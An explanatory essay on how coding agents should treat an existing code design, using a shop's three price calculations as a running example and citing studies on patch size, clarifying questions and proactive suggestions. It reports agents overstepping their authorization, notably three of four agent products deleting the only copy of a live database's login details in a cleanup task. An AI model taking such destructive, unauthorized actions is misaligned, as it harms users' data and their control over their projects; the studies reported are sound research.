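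The shop would have this problem halfway through its move to a shared price function. Even if the rule file required the shared function, an agent adding the gift-order page would see that one sentence alongside two working examples of the old design. The owner could name the two old calculations in the file and tell agents not to copy them. An automated check that rejects any new price calculation outside the shared function would be more reliable, because it would work even if the agent ignored the rule.

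An agent also has to weigh the rules in the file against what the user says now. Codex's silence in Parikh's test is worrying because the owner, though free to overrule the file, may have forgotten what it says. A short reminder would let them decide with the rules in mind.

### Stating limits and asking for confirmation

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do things the user hasn't authorized, such as deleting files, reading passwords or changing settings. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one holds the only copy of the login details for a live database. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four agent products deleted the login details.

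In part of the study, the researchers tested whether it helps to tell the agent what it may do. They gave Claude Code 76 tasks, with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorized.

| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the paragraph | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paragraph helped with all three models, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a larger set of tasks where the researchers also varied the wording, the files and other details, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. MiniMax's rate without the paragraph was only 6.6% in another run of the 76 tasks.

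Qu and colleagues see the paragraph as a problem for safety tests. If a test states the limits, an agent can pass by matching its actions to the text without working out what the user would want. Following the text may be enough for a user who only wants to protect some files. But the shop's owner can't list every design decision an agent should leave alone, so the agent still has to infer most of the limits.

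The larger set of 500 tasks also gives some evidence about asking for confirmation. One of the four products, OpenHands, asks before continuing, while the others were set up to act more freely.

| Model | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 27.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.2% | 6.6% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 4.5% | 13.5% | 13.1% | 12.8% |

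Agents in OpenHands overstepped much less often than agents in the other products, whichever model they used. They also completed slightly more of their tasks (75%, compared with 70% to 74%), so doing less work doesn't seem to explain the difference.

Asking for confirmation may not fully explain the difference between the products. They also differ in their instructions and tools, and the researchers left out OpenHands runs that timed out. A better test would turn confirmation on and off in the same product. The researchers ran the agents with permission checks disabled, so Claude Code's 27.7% doesn't apply to users who approve each action.

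The rates may be somewhat too high. Judgments of whether an agent had overstepped were based on fixed rules, and when people rechecked 50 runs, they disagreed with about a quarter of the violations flagged. All of these false alarms came from one type of task.

None of this measures changes to a design. A tool that asks before deleting a file might still edit all three price calculations without asking, since the user is using it to edit code.

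### Removing unneeded code afterward

If instructions don't keep a patch small, an agent or another program can try to trim it before anyone reviews it. Goel and colleagues tested several ways of trimming patches that had already solved problems from SWE-bench Verified. Their standard was the stricter of their checks, which also counts a block as needed if it makes the program behave like the developer's version.

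In the self-audit, each model had to justify every block of its own patch and remove the ones it couldn't justify. In pruning, a program undid each block in turn and left it out if the tests still passed. The program could use only tests available in normal work, namely the project's existing tests and those the agent ran. The researchers also tried using the patch as it stood when the agent's own tests first passed.

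Precision here is the share of removed blocks that were really unneeded. Recall is the share of all unneeded blocks that the method removed.

| Method | Patches | Precision | Recall | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the agent's tests first pass | 3,031 | Not measured | Not measured | 97.3% |
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Prune with the agent's tests | 2,495 | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
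| Prune with the agent's and the project's tests | 2,495 | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

Stopping early removed only 2% of the code blocks, because most of the unneeded code was already there when the tests first passed.

Self-audit is the safer of the other two methods, but it misses almost two thirds of the unneeded code. The models were somewhat selective about what they removed. Among blocks that the tests didn't require, they removed 40.5% of those that made the program behave differently from the developer's version, but only 14.7% of those that matched it. Still, about a third of the blocks they removed were needed under the stricter standard. Most of these removals didn't break the patch, because a block can match the developer's behavior without any test covering it.

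Pruning finds more unneeded code but also removes a lot of code that is needed. Using both the agent's tests and the project's tests, it removed 863 blocks, about 400 unneeded and 460 needed, and roughly 270 of the 2,495 patches stopped working. Most of the wrongly removed code handled cases that neither set of tests covered. The method could also be applied to only 37% of the patches, mainly because the others had no suitable test command or failed an initial check.

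Goel and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between precision and recall. For most users, self-audit seems better, because a missing block can break the program, while an unneeded one takes a reviewer some time.

Pruning is especially unsuitable for design changes. If the shop's owner had asked for the merge, pruning would still undo the phone-order and invoice edits, because no test requires them. The shop would end up with a shared function that only the checkout uses and two old calculations that the owner wanted to replace. A model auditing its own patch could avoid this, because the owner's request justifies both edits.

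### Rewriting the patch

A second model can also rewrite a patch instead of only removing blocks from it. Luo and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet finished patches from four agent programs and asked it to make them more concise. The patches became much shorter. SWE-agent's, for example, originally had 691% more changes than the developers' patches, and the rewritten ones had 42% more. So a prompt can greatly reduce patch size in whole projects, at least when conciseness is the main task. But the rewritten patches solved 29 to 44 fewer problems for each program, a loss of 8% to 15%.

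Luo and colleagues then trained a smaller model for the same job, using pairs of long and short patches, including some that were already concise and needed no change. The four programs' patches had made an average of 242% more changes than the developers' patches, and the model reduced this to 4%. Three of the four programs solved at least as many problems as before.

Within those totals, the trained model broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had worked, or about 7%, and repaired 121 that hadn't. A user who has already tested a patch and knows it works gains nothing from repairs to other patches, but takes on a risk of about 7% that the rewrite will break it.

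The researchers avoided this damage by running tests after each rewrite and restoring the original patch when the tests failed. They then lost no working patches, and each program solved 23 to 42 more problems. But they used the benchmark's own tests, which also determine whether a problem counts as solved. A developer would have to rely on weaker tests and would probably miss some of the damage.

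Tian and colleagues' method deals only with tangled refactoring. It uses a language model to judge whether each refactoring in a patch is necessary and safe, then keeps, removes or repairs that refactoring. For the agent that had pasted a test class over an unrelated file, the method removed the pasted code and kept the correct fix, and the patch then passed all its tests.

| Model doing the clean-up | Patches | Compiled before | Compiled after | Newly compiled | Stopped compiling | Newly solved |
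|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 476 | 94 | 141 | 53 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 70 | 174 | 110 | 6 | 16 |

On average, the share of patches that compiled rose from 19% to 38%, but only 2.8% of the patches solved their issue. Some of the improvement may have come from giving a second model another attempt at a broken patch, whether or not refactoring was the problem.

Tian and colleagues excluded patches that already solved their issue, so the results don't show how often the method would damage a good patch. The six patches that stopped compiling are a concern, since they make up 6% of those that had compiled before the DeepSeek clean-up and 9% of those that had compiled before the Gemini one. The researchers also had no reliable list of which refactorings were unnecessary, so they couldn't calculate precision or recall.

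## When should an assistant keep, question or change the design?

When a user's design looks wrong, an assistant could do only what the user asked, do that and also report any serious flaws, or improve the design without being asked.

### Three positions

An assistant that does only what the user asked avoids decisions that depend on things it doesn't know, such as the accountant's reasons or next year's plans. Its patch is also short, so a reviewer can check it quickly. If the shop's owner wants the three price calculations merged, they can ask for that.

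But users can ask only for what they have thought of. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 212 changes that open-source maintainers had merged and that later turned out to cause a defect. In one, a contributor changed how the testing tool Pytest recognizes a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's installed packages. The new check looked for a standard marker file, which the package manager conda doesn't create. Pytest therefore started collecting test files from installed packages, and the problem surfaced 23 days later.

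Patel and colleagues gave the original tasks to eleven models without mentioning the later defects. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases. When the researchers told them about the defect, the average success rate was 91.2%, so they had mostly failed because they didn't notice the problem. The test is hard because it uses only defects that the original developers missed.

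Whoever wanted the Pytest change did not want the defect, so an assistant has to look beyond the literal words of a request and consider how its change will affect the rest of the program. In the shop, if the assistant adds a discount only at the checkout, the checkout and the invoices could show different amounts, and the owner needs to know that.

An assistant can deal with much of this problem by reporting serious flaws. The user learns about them, still decides what to do and can easily ignore the message. Anthropic's guidance to Claude recommends roughly this approach. *Need Help?* (2024), a study of assistants that offer unprompted programming help, found that participants valued suggestions they "didn't know to ask for", including refactoring.

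The main problem with reporting flaws is that assistants are poor judges of which ones matter to maintainers. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 projects as they stood in January 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the old code for bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of the bugs that maintainers had fixed.

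A panel of models confirmed that 84% of the other findings were real bugs, and a person who checked a sample usually agreed with the panel. But Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years. In one setting, GPT-5.6 Sol reported 8,285 findings, or about 414 per project. At five minutes per finding, checking one project's list would take about 35 hours.

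Maintainers may have left some of these bugs alone only because nobody had reported them, but the results are still a good reason not to mention every flaw. An assistant adding a discount should mention flaws that affect the discount, could lose the shop money or data, or could weaken its security. It should leave out the rest unless the owner wants a full list. Looking for problems can also distract an agent from its task. When Patel and colleagues prompted agents to anticipate defects, the share of cases in which Claude Opus 5 avoided them rose by 11 percentage points, but such prompts often reduced success on the original tasks.

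The case for improving the design without asking is that owners often don't act on reports. A busy owner may never return to a note about duplicated calculations, and an agent that already has the relevant files open could merge them in minutes. The owner can reject the patch if they dislike the result.

That only works if the owner notices what is wrong with it. In a field study by Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, one developer complained that an assistant had missed the intent behind a design, because the repetition in the code was "necessary and unavoidable". The assistant had only made a suggestion, so the developer could ignore it. If the assistant had removed the repetition, the developer would have had to spot the mistake in a finished patch that might have passed every test.

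### A simple model of when to ask

A small calculation illustrates the value of asking the user a question. The numbers are invented because nobody has measured these quantities for real designs.

Suppose a redesign is better than the existing design with probability q. It gains B if it is better and loses L if it is worse. Reviewing it costs C, and asking the user first costs A. Leaving the design alone counts as 0. If the assistant makes the change unasked, the user always pays for the review, and the change is worth on average:

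qB − (1 − q)L − C

Now suppose the assistant asks, and the user always judges correctly. The user then approves only good redesigns, so the loss never occurs and the user reviews a redesign only with probability q. Asking is worth:

q(B − C) − A

The second value is higher than the first when:

A < (1 − q)(L + C)

The right-hand side is the damage and review time that asking avoids by preventing bad redesigns. Asking must also be better than leaving the design alone, which requires A < q(B − C).

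The table applies this to the merge and to a trivial cleanup, renaming a misleading variable in a line the assistant is already editing.

| | Merging the price calculations | Renaming a variable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the change is better (q) | 70% | 95% |
| Gain if better (B) | 20 hours | 3 minutes |
| Loss if worse (L) | 30 hours | 2 minutes |
| Cost of review (C) | 1 hour | 30 seconds |
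| Cost of asking (A) | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Value of changing unasked | 4 hours | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| Value of asking first | 13.1 hours | 23 seconds |
| Asking is better if it costs less than | 9.3 hours | 7.5 seconds |

With these numbers, merging without asking is worth more than doing nothing, but asking first is worth three times as much. The ten-minute question is worthwhile unless the assistant is about 99.5% sure of the merge, so an overconfident assistant that puts its chances at 95% would still ask.

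Asking the user about the variable would take more time than it could save, so the assistant should rename it without asking. But if the better name would save only 30 seconds, reviewing the change would use up all the time saved, so the assistant should keep the existing name.

A note in the assistant's closing message takes less of the owner's time than a question, but the owner may not answer it. If the note takes a minute to read and has a 50% chance of leading the owner to consider the merge, it is worth about 6.6 hours, compared with 4 hours for merging unasked. The note is the better choice as long as that chance is above about 30%. Reporting is therefore the better default for a large redesign.

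*Value of Information* (2026) generalizes this reasoning. For each question, the agent estimates how much each possible answer would improve its decision, averages over the answers and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest positive result, or acts if no result is positive. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that the information from a question has no positive value if the answer would not change what the agent believes, what it may do or how good its options are. If an assistant would keep the three calculations separate whatever the owner replied, it has no reason to ask about them.

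### When the user can't judge the plan

Real users sometimes approve bad redesigns and refuse good ones. If the user approves good ones with probability g and bad ones with probability b, asking is worth:

qg(B − C) − (1 − q)b(L + C) − A

Suppose the shop's owner would approve 90% of good merges and 50% of bad ones. Asking is then worth about 7.2 hours instead of 13.1, which is still more than merging without asking. If the owner approves everything, the assistant learns nothing about the design by asking. In that case g and b are both 1, and the formula reduces to the value of merging without asking minus the time lost to the question.

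Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026) describes a case like this from August 2026. A developer was building a website with a coding agent, which had just connected the site to the streaming service Twitch. The agent proposed a follow-up to make the connection more resilient. Its plan mentioned a "durable subscription ownership record" and a "safe cleanup tombstone". The developer writes that he didn't understand a single word, but he trusted the agent and approved the plan.

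The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent reviewing the result found it too flawed to save. The developer then told the agent to split the work into smaller pieces. A few hours later, he had a lot of new code with tests, including a way to recover if Twitch issued a login token that the site failed to store. He asked for a review of whether the code was useful enough to justify maintaining it. The answer was no, and the project had lost a day.

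The agent had asked first, as it should for a large change. But it described the plan in terms the developer couldn't assess, so his approval wasn't evidence that the plan was good. Splitting the task into pieces didn't help, because the combined result was still something the website didn't need. The developer concluded that he must understand what an agent plans to do before it writes any code.

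An assistant can help by asking about consequences the user understands. It could have asked how much it would matter if a streamer occasionally had to reconnect their Twitch account, and said that preventing this would add a lot of code. If the user still can't judge, the assistant should recommend the smaller option, because the user can add complexity later if a problem appears.

People seem to think harder about plans than about individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

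### When programmers welcome suggestions

How much a suggestion disrupts a developer also depends on when it arrives. Kuo and colleagues had 15 professional developers work as usual for five days with an assistant that offered unprompted advice on code quality. It offered advice 229 times, and developers could open, dismiss or ignore it.

| When the assistant made the offer | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
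|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed finished changes | 155 | 52% | Not stated |
| After the developer wrote an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Developers who have just committed changes are at a natural stopping point and may already be thinking about quality, while those who have just declined an edit usually have something else in mind. One participant said the offers felt like advertising. Developers can also open an offer without agreeing with it, and only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable.

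In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), 18 people programmed with an assistant that only responded to requests and with two versions that also acted without being asked. The more active versions made participants more efficient but interrupted their work. The interruptions were less of a problem when they could see where in the code the assistant was working. Some participants felt they understood their own code less well and worried about maintaining it. Poor understanding is a particular concern with redesigns, because the user has to work with the new structure afterward.

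How often an assistant speaks up also matters. Participants in *Need Help?* who received frequent suggestions wanted fewer. However, these studies mostly concern people typing in an editor. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) warns that findings about interrupting live work may not apply to messages that an agent leaves for later. It proposes comparing three policies: showing every problem the agent detects, waiting until the developer is idle, and showing a problem only when the estimated disruption is low enough.

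### When agents should ask for clarification

Agents often guess when they should ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent would usually discover a gap only after starting work, and could then ask a simulated human about it. Four models from early 2026 solved 67% to 85% of the software engineering tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 1% to 9% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

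The models asked about only 24% to 36% of the gaps in these tasks. Trinh and colleagues deliberately chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary work. They also showed that training can improve how a model asks. A smaller model they trained asked better questions and succeeded more often.

Their score also penalizes needless questions. It is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves and precision is the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve four out of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

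A few good questions can be as useful as a longer list. For *Asking What Matters* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed information from descriptions of real software problems. A coding agent solved 22.4% of these problems without asking anything and 41.6% with the full descriptions. When GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions on its behalf, the agent solved 35.6%. When a small model that the researchers had trained to ask useful questions asked an average of 3.0, the agent solved 36.8%.

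The training rewarded questions that a user could realistically answer. A user can copy an error message into the chat, but probably can't explain the order in which internal parts of the program run. Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate was 24.4%, barely higher than with no questions.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured how much an agent's questions demand of the user's attention, though in simulated customer service rather than programming. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, and limited each conversation to one, two or three optional questions. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their original score. But the agents could earn much of that score without asking anything. They kept only 49% to 80% of the extra points that came from asking, so a strict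 limit also loses some valuable answers.

When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, they found the conversations more tiring if the questions were less worthwhile. The length of the questions made little difference, so an assistant can take several sentences to ask about a design if the user needs the background.

Models also differ in how much they gain from each question. In one set of telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Users should give a model more freedom to ask questions if it gains more from each one.

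Agents adjust to the task and the user to some extent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In *LHAW* (2026), an agent that believed it was working for a busy executive completed less of the work than one working for a supervisor, but each question helped it more.

These experiments test missing requirements, and their simulated users always have time to reply. Nobody has tested whether questions about a design lead to code that is easier to change a year later.

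### Four versions of the shop

The right response to the student discount depends on why the shop has three price calculations.

**The duplication is harmless.** Suppose students buy only through the website, never need invoices, and the shop changes its prices once every two years. The assistant should add the discount at the checkout, leave the other calculations alone, and mention in one sentence that prices for phone orders and invoices are calculated separately. It shouldn't stop to propose merging the calculations, because the shop would take years to recover the time spent reviewing the change.

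**The copies round prices differently.** The checkout charges 25 cents of tax on three notebooks, and the invoice program shows 24. Following the principle of Chesterton's fence, the assistant should first look for a reason in the comments and history. If it finds none, it should add the discount without changing how either copy rounds, and tell the owner about the difference.

The assistant should give the owner the notebook example and ask whether the one-cent difference is intentional, which the owner can check with the accountant. "Should I unify the rounding strategy?" would be a poor way to ask, because the owner may not know what that involves. If the difference turns out to be a bug, the assistant can propose the merge as a separate patch.

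**The discount must apply everywhere.** If the owner wants students to pay the same price however they order, the task requires changes in all three places, so making them isn't overreach. Editing only the checkout would leave the task unfinished.

The shop now has one rule for student discounts, so the assistant can write that rule once and have all three programs use it. It still doesn't have to merge everything, and each program can keep its own tax calculation and rounding. If the user asks only to "add a student discount", the assistant should ask whether it covers phone orders, because the answer changes which files it has to edit.

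**The copies differ for a legal reason.** Suppose the invoice program serves business customers in another country, where the law requires tax to be calculated separately for each item. Merging the calculations would then be a mistake, even if it made the code neater. The assistant should keep them separate. If the reason isn't written down, it should offer to add a comment explaining it and a test that fails if somebody merges them later.

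The assistant should ask the owner to confirm the requirement with the accountant rather than rely on its own knowledge of tax law, which may be outdated or apply to the wrong country. It also needs to know how the relevant country taxes discounted goods before it changes the invoices.

### Security flaws

In the calculation, leaving a design alone counted as 0, but leaving a security flaw alone can be very expensive. Suppose the assistant discovers that the checkout accepts whatever price the customer's browser sends, so a customer could change the price of a $20 book to one cent. The assistant should report this at the top of its message, even though the owner asked only about discounts. The owner could too easily miss it at the end of a list of optional cleanups.

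The assistant should also make sure that its own code doesn't depend on the flaw, for example by computing the discount from the shop's stored price. If fixing the rest of the checkout takes one line, the assistant can include the fix and say so. If the fix means restructuring how the shop handles payments, the assistant should ask first, because a rushed redesign could stop customers from paying.

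When asked, agents can identify many of the flaws they copy, so it is worth asking them to check specifically for security problems before they hand over their work.

### New projects

In a new project, there is little or no design to preserve, and a wrong choice is still easy to undo. The assistant can choose most of the structure itself and should limit its questions to what the software has to do.

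*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these questions help. Agents received incomplete requests for 100 tasks built from real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. They could question a simulated client only before writing code.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

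The figures are the share of tasks in which the software passed every test. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions first, at 67%. The agents had instructions to ask about important details. The simulated client knew all the requirements, so a real client would probably be less helpful.

In the original jobs, clients also tended to reveal missing requirements early. On average, 69% of the requirements revealed after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

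Garg recommends settling the design in stages before the assistant writes any code. The user and the assistant first agree on what the software should do, then on its parts, how the parts interact and what each can expect from the others. He bases this proposal on his own experience, and accepts that it may take too much time for a small, one-off task.

### Novices

A novice may not know whether three price calculations should be combined into one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. A language model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so a session that went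 badly could also have made its user look less expert.

In this analysis, expertise means knowledge of the task, not of programming. An accountant who has never written Python can be an expert on the accounting rules a Python program must follow. The shop's owner may know a great deal about invoices but nothing about shared functions.

When the user is a novice, the assistant should make ordinary coding decisions itself and ask the user about prices, customers and legal duties. It should explain a serious flaw by its effect, for example that a student could pay $18 and receive an invoice for $20. A novice is more likely to approve whatever the assistant proposes, so the assistant has more reason to avoid ambitious redesigns.

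### Unattended agents

An agent working overnight can't get a quick answer, so asking a question may take hours instead of minutes. Even then, asking about the merge could be worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, asking was better than merging without permission as long as it took less than 9.3 hours.

The agent can usually keep working, though. It can add the discount, leave the three calculations separate and ask about merging them in the pull request. If it has time left, it can also prepare the merged version as a separate draft, so the owner can see what would change. The draft should list any prices that come out differently, and the agent shouldn't build on it before the owner decides.

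Sometimes the agent can't finish the task without an answer. If it doesn't know whether the discount covers phone orders, it can start by applying the discount only at checkout and state that assumption at the top of the pull request. The owner can easily extend the discount the next day. Invoices already sent are much harder to correct, so an agent should not deploy code based on a guess if that code would send invoices, charge customers or delete records before anyone can check it.
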